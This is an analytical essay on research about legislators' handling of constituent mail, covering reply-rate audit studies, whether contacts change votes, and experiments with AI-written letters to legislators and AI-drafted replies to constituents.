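In *Essays on State Legislative Staffers* (2021), Landgrave, working with Nicholas Weller, coded who had written each of nearly 3,000 previously unanalysed email replies from the 2008 experiment. Legislators wrote roughly three times as many as staff did. In Congress, by contrast, Abernathy found no office in which the member sorted the mail. In many states hardly any replies came from aides. Staff answered more in professionalised legislatures, which have higher salaries, longer sessions and more employees.

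The racial gap was smaller in those legislatures too. In a legislature of average professionalism, DeShawn was about 5 percentage points less likely than Jake to get an answer. The estimated gap shrank by 3 points for each standard deviation increase in professionalism and disappeared in the most professional legislatures. Landgrave and Weller suggest that aides work under office routines and strict norms of courtesy to constituents, and that offices often give constituent work to minority staff.

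The evidence for this is weak. The estimated slope of three points has a standard error of 2.4, so the true slope could easily be zero, and Butler and Broockman had already looked for such a pattern in the same data and found none. A second index, which concentrates on staff support, gives a steeper slope that is still only marginally significant. Landgrave and Weller say that further tests confirmed a difference between the least and most professional legislatures. But states with large legislative staffs differ from other states in many ways besides who opens the email, so something else could explain that difference.

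In their replies, legislators were more likely to warn DeShawn than Jake that people with felony convictions may be barred from voting (0.86% of cases against 0.34%). Staff showed no significant difference. These percentages represent roughly 14 emails to DeShawn and five to Jake, so a handful of legislators could have produced the whole result, and the warning might have been well meant. Staff may discriminate less than legislators do, but no one seems to have shown it convincingly.

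### What a reply rate leaves out

Researchers count replies because two coders will rarely disagree about whether an office answered. But the count treats very different answers as the same. Butler and Broockman sent their emails the week before several states' voter registration deadlines and counted any reply that came by election day a month later, so an answer that arrived too late for Jake to register still counted. One legislator in Alaska apologised for the delay, explaining that messages about Sarah Palin, then the state's governor and a vice-presidential candidate, had swamped the inbox.

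Nineteen of the experiments in Costa's analysis also measured the quality of the answers, such as whether they were friendly or helpful. When only answers that met these standards counted, the average response rate fell from 53% to 45%. A helpful answer to a question about voter registration needs only a phone number, and the median reply Butler and Broockman received was 49 words long. The people who replied had presumably read the question, but it contained no opinion or argument for them to consider.

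*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes the replies legislators' offices sent when lobbyists for colleges emailed about student aid and building grants. Several offices sent form emails that thanked the lobbyist for "sharing your views" and praised education in general, but took no position on the item in question. Each of these would count as a success in an audit study. Costa cites work by Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling showing that elected officials also tailor their replies to the writer's policy preferences. An office can therefore have a high reply rate while telling different constituents different things.

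Swedish law requires officials to answer every request from the public, and to answer them equally. Costa therefore left out a Swedish experiment, in which nearly 100% of officials replied. A reply in Sweden shows that the official obeyed the law, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show how interested the official was.

AI could bring any office's reply rate to the same figure without a law. Suppose an imaginary office receives 100 policy emails, of which aides read 60 and answer 53. It then installs a system that answers every email, and the aides, who no longer have to draft replies, read only 20. The reply rate rises from 53% to 100%, while the number of emails anyone reads falls by two-thirds. A researcher running an audit study would record a large improvement. By Bovens's standard, constituents would have gained only if the replies gave an account of the member's position, and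 by Mansbridge's they would have lost most of the listening.

Discrimination could disappear from the data in the same way. Suppose aides read 60% of the emails from people with names like Jake's and 55% of those from people with names like DeShawn's, and continue to do so after software starts answering every email. Aides would be as biased as before in whose emails they read, but comparing reply rates would no longer reveal it, because both groups would always get replies.

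These objections matter little to someone who only wants to know how to register to vote. Jake and DeShawn asked for a correct phone number, and a system that sent it to both of them within a minute would have done better than the offices of 2008, which left more than four in ten messages unanswered. The reply rate is a reasonable measure of that kind of service but a poor measure of accountability, and it will get worse as replies become easier to produce. This matters for interpreting the audit studies that researchers have since run with AI-written letters.

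### Whether messages changed votes

Votes are better evidence than replies that someone took in what constituents wrote. If legislators who hear from constituents vote differently from those who don't, someone must have noticed at least which side the constituents were on.

Daniel Bergan ran an experiment with a coalition campaigning for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire. The coalition's supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. The emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points, according to Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*. That is a surprisingly large effect, especially since each legislator in the group got only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay adds that many were probably form letters, although the original paper doesn't specify.

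Bergan then ran a second experiment with Rick Cole in Michigan, where a coalition wanted schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes the design. A consulting firm called people in the districts of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short description of the bill, and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm put anyone who agreed straight through to the legislator's office. Some legislators were assigned 22 calls, some 33 and some 65, and a control group got none. Those assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

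The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan explains that state legislators seldom hear from anyone on minor bills, so even a few calls stand out. But with only 148 seats in Michigan's legislature to divide among four groups, the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest difference between 22 calls and 65. The bill had attracted little publicity and the parties had not taken clear sides on it, and Bergan expects smaller effects on more prominent and partisan issues.

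It is doubtful how far these results apply to Congress. A New Hampshire state representative has about 3,000 constituents, while a member of the US House has nearly 250 times as many and receives a thousand or more messages each week. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The paper gets the figure for Congress by scaling up by population and then doubling to allow for the heavier mail, so the figure illustrates the difference in scale but is too rough to plan around.

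Bergan writes that constituent contacts are potentially powerful because they demonstrate commitment to an issue. But the Michigan callers had not thought of calling on their own. A stranger rang them, described a bill and connected the call, and all they had to do was agree and talk for a minute. The legislators probably couldn't tell, so if Bergan is right, they were responding to more commitment than the callers had shown. Advocacy groups were thus making contact easier, and perhaps benefiting from legislators' ignorance of it, well before chatbots could write letters. If legislators come to assume that most letters took no effort, three emails may no longer sway anyone.

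Who makes contact seems to matter as much as what they say. Camp and colleagues worked with three lobbyists in four experiments in two state legislatures, and found that the lobbying did not affect whether legislators co-sponsored bills or endorsed programmes on Twitter. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who advocated for other veterans met 22 legislators face to face, to no effect, while a nonpartisan legislative staffer who presented the same information raised support by about 4 points. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which phone calls from an interest group's employee had no effect, but calls from constituents showed some sign of persuading. The contacts that worked came from people whose votes the legislator needed or whose neutrality the legislator trusted, and a letter that a campaign's software might have written has neither advantage.

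Giving legislators survey results from their districts, instead of letters, can also influence their votes. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They sent a randomly selected half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. Sevenans (2021), in *How Public Opinion Information Changes Politicians' Opinions and Behavior*, found in a survey experiment that Belgian members of parliament shifted their own opinions when they learned what the public thought, which is one possible explanation for the change in votes.

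In New Mexico, constituents' views affected votes even though legislators hadn't read anything they wrote. An accurate count that arrived before the vote was enough. This is the best experimental support for the idea that AI could strengthen representation by improving the mail report, which in most of the offices Abernathy studied didn't clearly record who was for and who was against. But Butler and Nickerson used a survey, while a mail report, however accurate, counts only the people who wrote in.

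### What offices believed their constituents wanted

Mail from constituents did not keep state politicians well informed about opinion in their districts, and may have misled them. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 state legislative politicians to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues in 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Broockman and Skovron suspect that contact from constituents is partly to blame, since Republican citizens had been especially likely to get in touch with legislators.

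Congressional staff did no better at judging constituents' opinions. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), compared their guesses with estimates from polling, and found the guesses systematically wrong. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions, and aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. In Abernathy's survey, senior aides commonly approve the replies and receive the mail report.

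The same survey included an experiment in which the researchers described a batch of letters about a bill and varied who had sent them. Aides thought letters from employees of a large local company were more representative of the district than letters from people identified only as constituents. The nurse might therefore have done better to write as a hospital employee.

Officials also discount people who disagree with them. Bergan describes two online surveys in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local policymakers a constituent's letter, randomly assigned to support or oppose a controversial policy. Policymakers who disagreed with the letter rated its writer as less knowledgeable. With Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan, Bergan repeated the experiment with local elected officials and an email about the minimum wage. Officials rated writers who disagreed with them lower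 on all five measures: how well they understood the issue, how representative they were, how sincere they were, how strongly they held their view, and how likely they were to have written the email themselves rather than sent a form letter.

Officials gave the writer more credit for understanding the issue when the email summarised and cited a study in support of its position, and doing so did not lower the writer's ratings on the other measures. Claiming to have read a lot about the subject worked less well. The ratings concerned hypothetical writers, so they may not predict how an official treats real mail. But if citing a study earned respect because it took some knowledge, writers could lose that advantage now that a chatbot will add a citation to anyone's letter on request.

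Few officials looked at better information about their constituents' opinions when it was offered. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 sitting legislators to view an online dashboard of opinion among their own constituents, based on a large national survey from 2016. According to PoliSciData, a website that summarises political science research, 11% looked in the first of the two experiments and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

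*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) concludes from a field experiment of this kind that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. That may be too harsh, since some legislators may have missed the unsolicited dashboard link in a crowded inbox or distrusted it. The New Mexico legislators used similar information when it arrived unasked and concerned proposals they were about to vote on. The two results are consistent if officials won't look for opinion data but will act on it when someone gives it to them at the right moment.

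An AI summary of the mail could fail for the same reason as the dashboard. Half of Abernathy's offices that had a mail report didn't send it to the member, and a better report would leave members just as misinformed if they didn't read it. The summary would be more likely to help if an aide brought it to the meeting where the member decided how to vote on the bus grant.

### Casework as a record of action

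Casework leaves evidence outside the office's own letters. When a caseworker asks the Social Security Administration about the nurse's missing proof of disability, the agency typically logs the enquiry. Judge-Lord, Powell and Grimmer used such logs to study what members of Congress do for the people they represent. They filed more than 400 requests for agency records and built a database of 611,239 requests from legislators to federal agencies. Members' offices were doing a great deal of work for people who had asked for help, even if they neglected other things.

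The researchers also used the records to compare experienced members of Congress with newer ones. *Experienced members of Congress and larger staffs improve constituent services*, a summary from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that experienced members did more policy work and also more constituent work, such as contacting the tax authorities or the Department of Veterans Affairs about someone's case. This contradicts the common complaint that "Potomac fever" makes long-serving politicians lose interest in the people back home. Judge-Lord attributes the difference to capacity, because experienced members often have more staff.

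This is some evidence for Neblo's hope that offices would put time saved by AI to good use, and against The GovLab's suspicion that they wouldn't. When members gained capacity, they maintained their service to constituents even as they took on other work. But experienced members also have leadership posts and the influence that comes with them, which is different from having an extra hour of a junior aide's time. The finding also concerns casework and may not apply to reading policy mail.

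Agency records are a better test of an office than its reply rate because warmer letters to constituents don't change those records. But they count an office's contacts with the agency, not the results. An office could forward every request with a standard cover note, and AI would make that easier. To learn whether offices that adopt AI are more likely to obtain the document the nurse needs, researchers would have to follow cases through to the agency's decision.

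## Experiments with AI-written letters to representatives

Bergan thinks constituents' messages can sway legislators because getting in touch shows commitment. A letter that a chatbot wrote for a constituent shows less commitment because it took her less effort. How much information the legislator's office loses depends on how much it could have learned from the effort of writing a letter unaided.

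### Effort as a sign of how much people care

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the effort of writing a letter has long shown politicians how much an issue matters to people, particularly when several constituents make the same points.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people in the district want the late bus back, and the most time each would spend on a letter is spread evenly between zero and an hour. If a letter takes 45 minutes, only the 250 who care most will write, and on average they would have been willing to spend about 52 minutes. If a chatbot reduces the time to two minutes, 967 people will write, and their average falls to 31 minutes. The office can now infer less from each letter about how strongly its writer feels, but the number of letters is a much better guide to how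 many people want the bus. An office that knew about the chatbot could make good use of that number, but one that didn't would think 967 people cared as much as the original 250 did.

This assumes that each letter comes from a different real person. If a campaign can invent the writers, the office can't tell how many people want the bus or how much they want it.

Sending a letter to a legislator took little effort even before language models. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) took its sample letters from Resistbot, a service that advertises that users can write and send one in less than two minutes. Many of the sample letters were near-duplicates. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, Cluverius (2017) argues that email had made 10,000 messages cost about as much as 100, so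 legislators could no longer judge the value of messages by their number and would have to rely on whether they trusted the source. In a survey of state legislators, Cluverius found that the number of messages had no effect on how they responded on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones.

The second result seems to conflict with Bergan's experiments, in which contacts about little-known bills changed votes. But the New Hampshire legislators received very few emails, and in Michigan extra calls made no detectable difference. Perhaps legislators take a few messages on an obscure bill as a sign that somebody cares, but see a large number as the work of an organised group. Whatever the reason, the volume of messages had lost much of its value years before ChatGPT.

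Before language models, offices could recognise mass-produced mail because it was repetitive. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which governed how internet providers treat traffic. One organised campaign sent more than eight million, and a college student on the other side used a script to send seven million. According to Brookings, only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, so the manipulation was easy to detect. Language models can avoid this repetition by wording every comment differently.

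In Blackwood (2023), *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, a Cornell University news release, Kreps suggests that the move from letters to email changed constituent mail more than the move from email templates to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. That is probably true of the effort involved, since a template and a chatbot both reduce the work to a minute or two. But an office can easily recognize 500 copies of a template, and recognizing AI-written letters may be harder.

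### A parallel from job applications

Nobody seems to have measured how representatives' offices changed their use of constituent letters after ChatGPT was released. Economists have measured a similar change for job applications, where readers also look for signs of effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely it fitted the job. One criterion was whether the proposal showed that the applicant had read the post, which is close to what the nurse looks for in a reply.

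Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between proposals) improved the applicant's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value higher-scoring proposals, because they took more effort, and applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job.

After ChatGPT's release, the average proposal score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, while the median time between opening a post and applying fell from 42 seconds to 26. Employers became much less willing to pay for a high score, which no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time.

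Even before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored applications but showed no detectable interest in the more general qualities that Galdin and Silbert scored, such as clear English and a professional tone. If aides read letters the same way, the office loses little when a chatbot corrects the grammar in a nurse's letter about the number 14 bus, but it loses more when a chatbot can supply details like her shift that ends at ten for someone who has never ridden that bus.

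Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with the written signal removed. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effects would presumably be smaller in a market where proposals still conveyed a little information. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, found that employers gave cover letters less weight within six months of an AI writing tool's arrival. It adds that the loss could be worse in markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives. Legislators do have alternatives, including district polls and public meetings, but hardly any of the legislators Kalla and Porter invited looked at the free opinion data.

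The parallel is imperfect because effort was probably a better signal in hiring than in constituent mail. In Galdin and Silbert's model, abler workers find it easier to write a good proposal, and employers want to know about ability. A representative's office wants to know how much the nurse cares, but how easily she writes depends mostly on her education and practice. A lawyer could write a letter in ten minutes that seems deeply felt. Employers also find out when they have hired the wrong person, whereas an office may never learn that it misjudged a letter, so it could take much longer than six months to adjust.

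### The field experiment on state legislators

Kreps and Kriner ran the main test of AI-written letters on real legislators in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In this audit study, they varied whether a person or an AI wrote each email.

Undergraduates at Cornell wrote letters taking a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Blackwood writes that the researchers trained GPT-3 on 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue, and had it generate 100 new ones for each position. They made up senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). They phoned about 30 legislators' offices beforehand to ask how much email came in, so that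 theirs wouldn't look like spam. A program then sent the letters, one every other day, and each legislator got a mixture of student and GPT-3 letters.

The experiment involved 32,398 emails, which other accounts round to anything from 32,000 to 35,000. *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), a column in The Inter-Mountain, puts the number of legislators at 7,132, or about four and a half emails each. The column also treats all the emails as AI-generated, although students wrote about half.

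Offices answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. The gap of 1.9 percentage points was statistically significant but small. If the emails divided evenly, it amounts to about 300 replies out of some 16,000 letters of each kind. The results varied by issue:

| Issue | Replies to GPT-3's letters compared with the students' |
|---|---|
| Gun control | Virtually the same |
| Health care | Virtually the same |
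| Education | Higher, but the difference could be chance |
| Policing | Lower, by up to about 4 points |
| Reproductive rights | Lower, by up to about 4 points |
| Taxes | Lower, by up to about 4 points |

Kreps and Kriner conclude that legislators may be susceptible to misuse of the technology. A former congressman from New York goes further in The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, writing that legislators "were conned by code", which the reply rates don't establish.

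None of the letters came from constituents. Students in upstate New York wrote the human ones under invented names, and GPT-3 imitated the students' letters. The experiment therefore shows that the imitations did almost as well as the originals, but not how either would have compared with a letter from someone who lived in the district. Both response rates were far below Costa's average of 53%, perhaps because these letters were about policy or because some offices doubted both kinds.

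A reply also doesn't mean that anyone believed the sender. One of GPT-3's letters on guns introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. The legislator wrote back agreeing about the Second Amendment, but asked whether Rebecca was really the writer's name and suggested meeting in person. Another legislator replied to "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, and thanked her by name for her support of reproductive health care. A count of replies treats these two responses the same.

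The lack of a reply isn't good evidence of disbelief either, since offices also ignored more than four-fifths of the students' letters. The former congressman recalls that briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of emails and calls. Such a tally could have included fake letters that the office never answered.

Legislators' comments after the researchers revealed the experiment are better evidence of what they believed about the letters than the reply rates are. Some had looked for local details and found none. Some represented districts so small that they didn't answer letters from people they had never heard of. One, from a less affluent district, said that constituents there "write like they talk", so the formal letters looked like spam or mail from elsewhere. Kreps found it heartening that legislators knew their constituents' voices so well.

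But a formal style only shows that a letter doesn't sound local. A local constituent who asks a chatbot for help may send an equally formal letter, and this legislator would ignore it. The other clues are less useful to a member of Congress, who can't know every constituent by name. An impostor can also ask a current model to write casually and mention a local road.

GPT-3's letters on gun control sometimes mixed up the two sides of the debate, an error that today's models seldom make in a short letter. Even so, GPT-3 wrote well enough that two publications disagree about who wrote one of the letters. Brookings attributes a gun letter beginning "I hope this letter finds you well" to GPT-3, while The New Republic attributes the same passage to the student. Brookings is probably right, since Kreps and Kriner wrote the Brookings account themselves.

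Models have improved since 2020, and better writing should narrow the gap in reply rates between AI-written and human-written letters. But few aides in 2020 had reason to suspect that software had written an ordinary email, and now they may suspect it of any well-written one. That suspicion could widen the gap or make offices less willing to answer anyone. No later field experiment appears to have sent legislators letters from a newer model, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

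### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

Even if real constituents have read and approved every letter, the office may misjudge who they are and how strongly they feel. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with political opinions, though not with letters to politicians.

In the main study, 1,501 writers, all UK adults, each received three political proposals from a pool of 100, on subjects such as immigration and climate policy. For each proposal, they rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the researchers asked the writer to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

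Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred it to the paragraph they had written themselves, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so convenience can't explain the preference.

Another 10,017 people, who did not know that AI had been used, then rated the paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues compared how the same writers came across with and without AI. They left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, since people would be unlikely to send the AI version in real life.

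| Readers' impression of the writer or paragraph | Change with AI (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought AI users were better educated and richer. AI multiplied the odds that a reader would put the writer in a higher category of education by 5.3. If the nurse's own paragraph gave her an even chance of seeming to have a degree, AI would raise that chance to about 84%. AI also multiplied the odds that a reader would put the writer in a higher income category by 4.4, and the odds that a reader would think the writer was a native English speaker by 4.1.

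These changes could mislead an aide trying to judge how much the nurse cares about her bus. She would seem surer of her view and a little more extreme, but less angry. An aide who takes firm language as a sign of commitment will overestimate how strongly she feels, while one who looks for anger will underestimate it.

Writers would also become harder to tell apart. AI made people whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant (the tenth percentile) appear 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for those who already seemed very sure of themselves (the ninetieth). Someone who mildly favours a later bus could end up sounding much like someone who will lose her job without it. When AI had helped, readers' impressions of writers were also less accurate, judged against what the writers reported about themselves.

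The office could also get the wrong idea of its district. Letters from hospital cleaners about a night bus might read as though well-off graduates had sent them, and politicians already had a poor sense of what their constituents wanted. Individual writers may benefit, though. Offices that give more attention to educated people would find it harder to favor them if they could no longer guess a writer's schooling from a letter, although they would still see the writer's name. But the legislator whose constituents "write like they talk" would presumably throw the cleaners' letters away.

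AI shifted readers' impressions less when it worked from the writer's own paragraph. Across 20 qualities scored out of 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating of agreement, 6.0 when it was told to improve the writer's paragraph, and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. The choice of model made little difference. A campaign website that turns a click on "I support the late bus" into a full letter is therefore likely to misrepresent its supporters more than a chatbot working from the nurse's own draft would misrepresent the nurse.

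Writers were happy for AI to make them seem clearer, but most disliked the idea that it might make their views look more extreme. In a second study with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues required some of them to acknowledge a notice about such effects before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between versions. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or which version they preferred. A constituent's approval of a letter is therefore weak evidence that it represents her accurately.

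Changing the model's output worked better, but it made the AI version less popular with writers. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. The researchers then had it generate several paragraphs and used other models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one that would seem closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by 55%. But writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the change, partly because it also made them seem less confident and clear. AI companies have little commercial reason to offer a more faithful writing assistant if fewer people want to use it.

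The last two studies tested whether any of this affects what readers do. In one, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's writer, who might return some of it with a profit. They entrusted 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI. In the other, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs written without AI. The effect was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer the most, and undetectable where it had changed them the least. So AI may help the nurse persuade an aide who doesn't suspect she used it, and it may help most when it gives the aide the least accurate impression of her.

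The participants were paid volunteers writing about issues they hadn't chosen, and the results had no consequences. The nurse would probably take more care over a letter about her own way home. Aides, who read hundreds of letters, may also judge them differently from people who read ten paragraphs in an online survey. Still, the participants could have corrected the AI's text and mostly left it unedited, which is a problem for anyone who expects human approval to keep AI-written mail accurate.

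### Help for people who find writing hard

The example of the 1,000 bus supporters assumed that everyone takes the same time to write a letter. Suppose instead that half need 45 minutes and the other half need 90, because English is their second language or they left school early. Nobody in the slower group will write, since none of them would spend more than an hour on a letter. The office will hear from 125 fluent people and may conclude that the others don't mind losing the bus. If a chatbot cuts the time to two minutes for everyone, both groups will write in equal numbers.

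The best argument for AI-written letters is that the effort of writing to a representative has always reflected how easily people write as well as how strongly they feel. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) mostly discuss the dangers, but they accept that help with drafting a letter to an elected official could strengthen civic engagement.

But a better letter may not get its writer more attention. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved applicants' cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get them more interviews. The models mainly improved the standardised parts of the letters, to which recruiters paid less attention. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. If representatives' offices react the same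 way, the advantage will return to constituents who write well without help.

In *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe, a legislator who reads and answers email from constituents, warns that conscientious representatives are the most vulnerable to AI-written arguments, because they feel obliged to reply seriously to something that took almost no effort to produce. McCabe also considers this unfair to people who take the time to write honestly in their own voice. The complaint about time is reasonable, since AI speeds up writing a long argument far more than it speeds up a legislator's careful reading of it. But an office that ignores letters because they sound like AI will also ignore people who could not have written without it. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI changed readers' impressions most for people whose own writing was weakest, so they may be the easiest to mistake for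 a machine.

It is also unclear how many people who have never written before would start. In *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy*, Schiff and Schiff describe a June 2023 survey of American adults. Half had never contacted any of their elected representatives, although 68% had tried tools like ChatGPT. Some respondents saw an email to a state legislator about an education funding bill and were told that ChatGPT had written it, while a control group saw the same email without being told. Those who were told were more likely to support individuals and advocacy groups using AI this way. They were no more inclined to contact politicians themselves, though Schiff and Schiff had expected them to be.

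One possible reason is that effort isn't the only thing that stops people from writing. Many of the non-writers in Neblo's survey thought members didn't care about their concerns, and a chatbot doesn't change that belief. Neblo argues that citizens remain willing to engage when the opportunity seems meaningful. If so, a faster way to send letters would help little by itself.

Schiff and Schiff also warned some respondents that mass AI-generated messages could lead politicians to doubt whether emails were authentic. These respondents thought legislators would pay less attention to emails and be less persuaded by them, but still supported the use of AI. People who trusted government more or had contacted it before were less supportive. Schiff and Schiff suggest that this group may have wanted to protect the influence they already had. If so, some opposition to AI-written letters comes from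 people who benefit when writing to a politician is hard.

*The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes plans for a larger follow-up survey experiment. It would test whether knowing about AI-written letters affects people's intention to contact politicians and their sense that politicians value what they write. The researchers do not appear to have published results, so we don't yet know whether people will stop sending emails if they expect them to count for less.

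## Experiments with AI-written replies to constituents

When an office answers the nurse, she has to judge the reply without knowing who or what wrote it, as legislators did with Kreps and Kriner's emails. Several experiments have asked members of the public to judge such replies. They mostly measured satisfaction or trust, neither of which shows whether anyone in the office read the constituent's letter.

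### What people like in a reply

Audit studies record whether a reply arrived. *Citizen Evaluations of Legislator–Constituent Communication* (Costa, 2020) examines how citizens judge their exchanges with legislators.

A British experiment tested how much the style and speed of an MP's reply matter to constituents. Soo, Weinberg and Dommett (2020), in *One moment, please*, asked 1,500 people to imagine contacting their MP about plastic waste by letter, homelessness by email, train fares on social media and NHS waiting times in person. For each subject, participants read one of nine descriptions of the MP's response, which combined three speeds with three styles. The automated response acknowledged the message and described constituents' opinions as very important. In the personalised response, the MP addressed the constituent by name, engaged with everything in the message and promised to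 campaign harder on the issue. In the third style, the MP asked the constituent for more details and invited them to the constituency office.

Participants then rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10. The averages for the email about homelessness were:

| Style of response | After 1–2 days | After 2 weeks | After more than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 3.02 | 3.25 | 2.37 |
| Personalised | 7.33 | 7.71 | 6.78 |
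| Invitation to discuss | 7.22 | 7.32 | 6.63 |

A personalised reply that took over a month scored more than twice as high as an automated one that came within two days. Results were similar for letters and social media, but style mattered less when people met the MP in person. AI can make replies faster and more personal, and this evidence suggests constituents would notice the personalisation far more than the speed.

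The style of the reply had a smaller effect on how likely people said they were to contact the MP again, raising it by at most about one point on a five-point scale.

The comparison unfairly favoured the personalised reply, because it also promised constituents what they wanted. An MP who disagreed with them could not honestly send it. The invitation to discuss the matter made no such promise and did almost as well. It is also harder to fake, because even if software writes the invitations, the MP has to find time for everyone who accepts.

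Participants read a description rather than an actual letter, and it stated as fact that the MP had engaged with everything they wrote. The nurse has to infer this from the text of the reply. The four or five extra points therefore measure how much people value attention when they are sure they have received it. One participant felt "fobbed off and my opinions not listened to" after an automated response, and might have felt the same about a personalised one after learning that software had written it.

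### Five kinds of reply

Sarah Kreps ran the main experiment on AI-written replies with Maurice Jakesch, also at Cornell. They published it in 2023 as *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?*, using GPT-3, the model that had written half the letters in the field experiment on legislators. As The GovLab describes it, they compared five kinds of reply to a constituent's query:

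- an ordinary reply that a person wrote
- a generic boilerplate reply
- a reply that a person wrote with AI support
- a reply that AI generated under strong human oversight
- a reply that AI generated on its own

Each participant judged all three AI replies and either the ordinary human reply or the boilerplate. They responded to the statement "the legislator can be trusted". The researchers told only some participants which replies AI had helped to draft.

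All three kinds of AI reply earned more trust than the boilerplate, especially those in which a person had been involved. The GovLab concludes broadly that generative AI increases constituents' trust, but this is true only in comparison with boilerplate, and the GovLab reports no such advantage over the ordinary human reply. Kreps and Jakesch were more careful, writing that AI correspondence with human oversight "may be received favorably" and warning against overstating the results.

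The relevant comparison is with what the office would have sent otherwise. For most of the bus emails, that would have been the boilerplate letter on transit, so an AI reply would probably raise trust. But some constituents used to get an individual letter from an aide, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that replacing those letters with AI replies would raise trust.

The gap between AI replies and boilerplate may also be smaller in practice. Participants who got the boilerplate saw it alongside three replies that addressed the query, which would make it look worse than it does to a constituent who receives only one letter.

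### What the disclosed and undisclosed groups can show

Participants who knew that AI had drafted a reply could react to that fact as well as to the text. The difference between their ratings and those of participants who read the same reply unaware of the AI is therefore the disclosure penalty, the trust a sender loses when the recipient learns that AI helped write the message.

AI replies can raise trust despite this penalty, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people rate the legislator's trustworthiness at 45 out of 100 after a boilerplate reply, 60 after an AI reply with no disclosure, and 52 after the same reply with disclosure. Disclosure lowers the rating by eight points but still leaves it seven points higher than boilerplate does. An office that cared only about trust ratings would use AI without disclosing it, because that would raise its rating by 15 points over boilerplate.

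This conflicts with the lesson Kreps drew. Stanford HAI's description of her seminar *The Promise and Perils of AI-Mediated Political Communication* (2023) says that citizens' responses to AI-generated tweets and emails point to the importance of disclosure, transparency and "human-in-the-loop accountability". There are good reasons to want all three, but if disclosure lowers trust, the case for it has to rest on constituents' right to know, and offices will have a motive to resist it.

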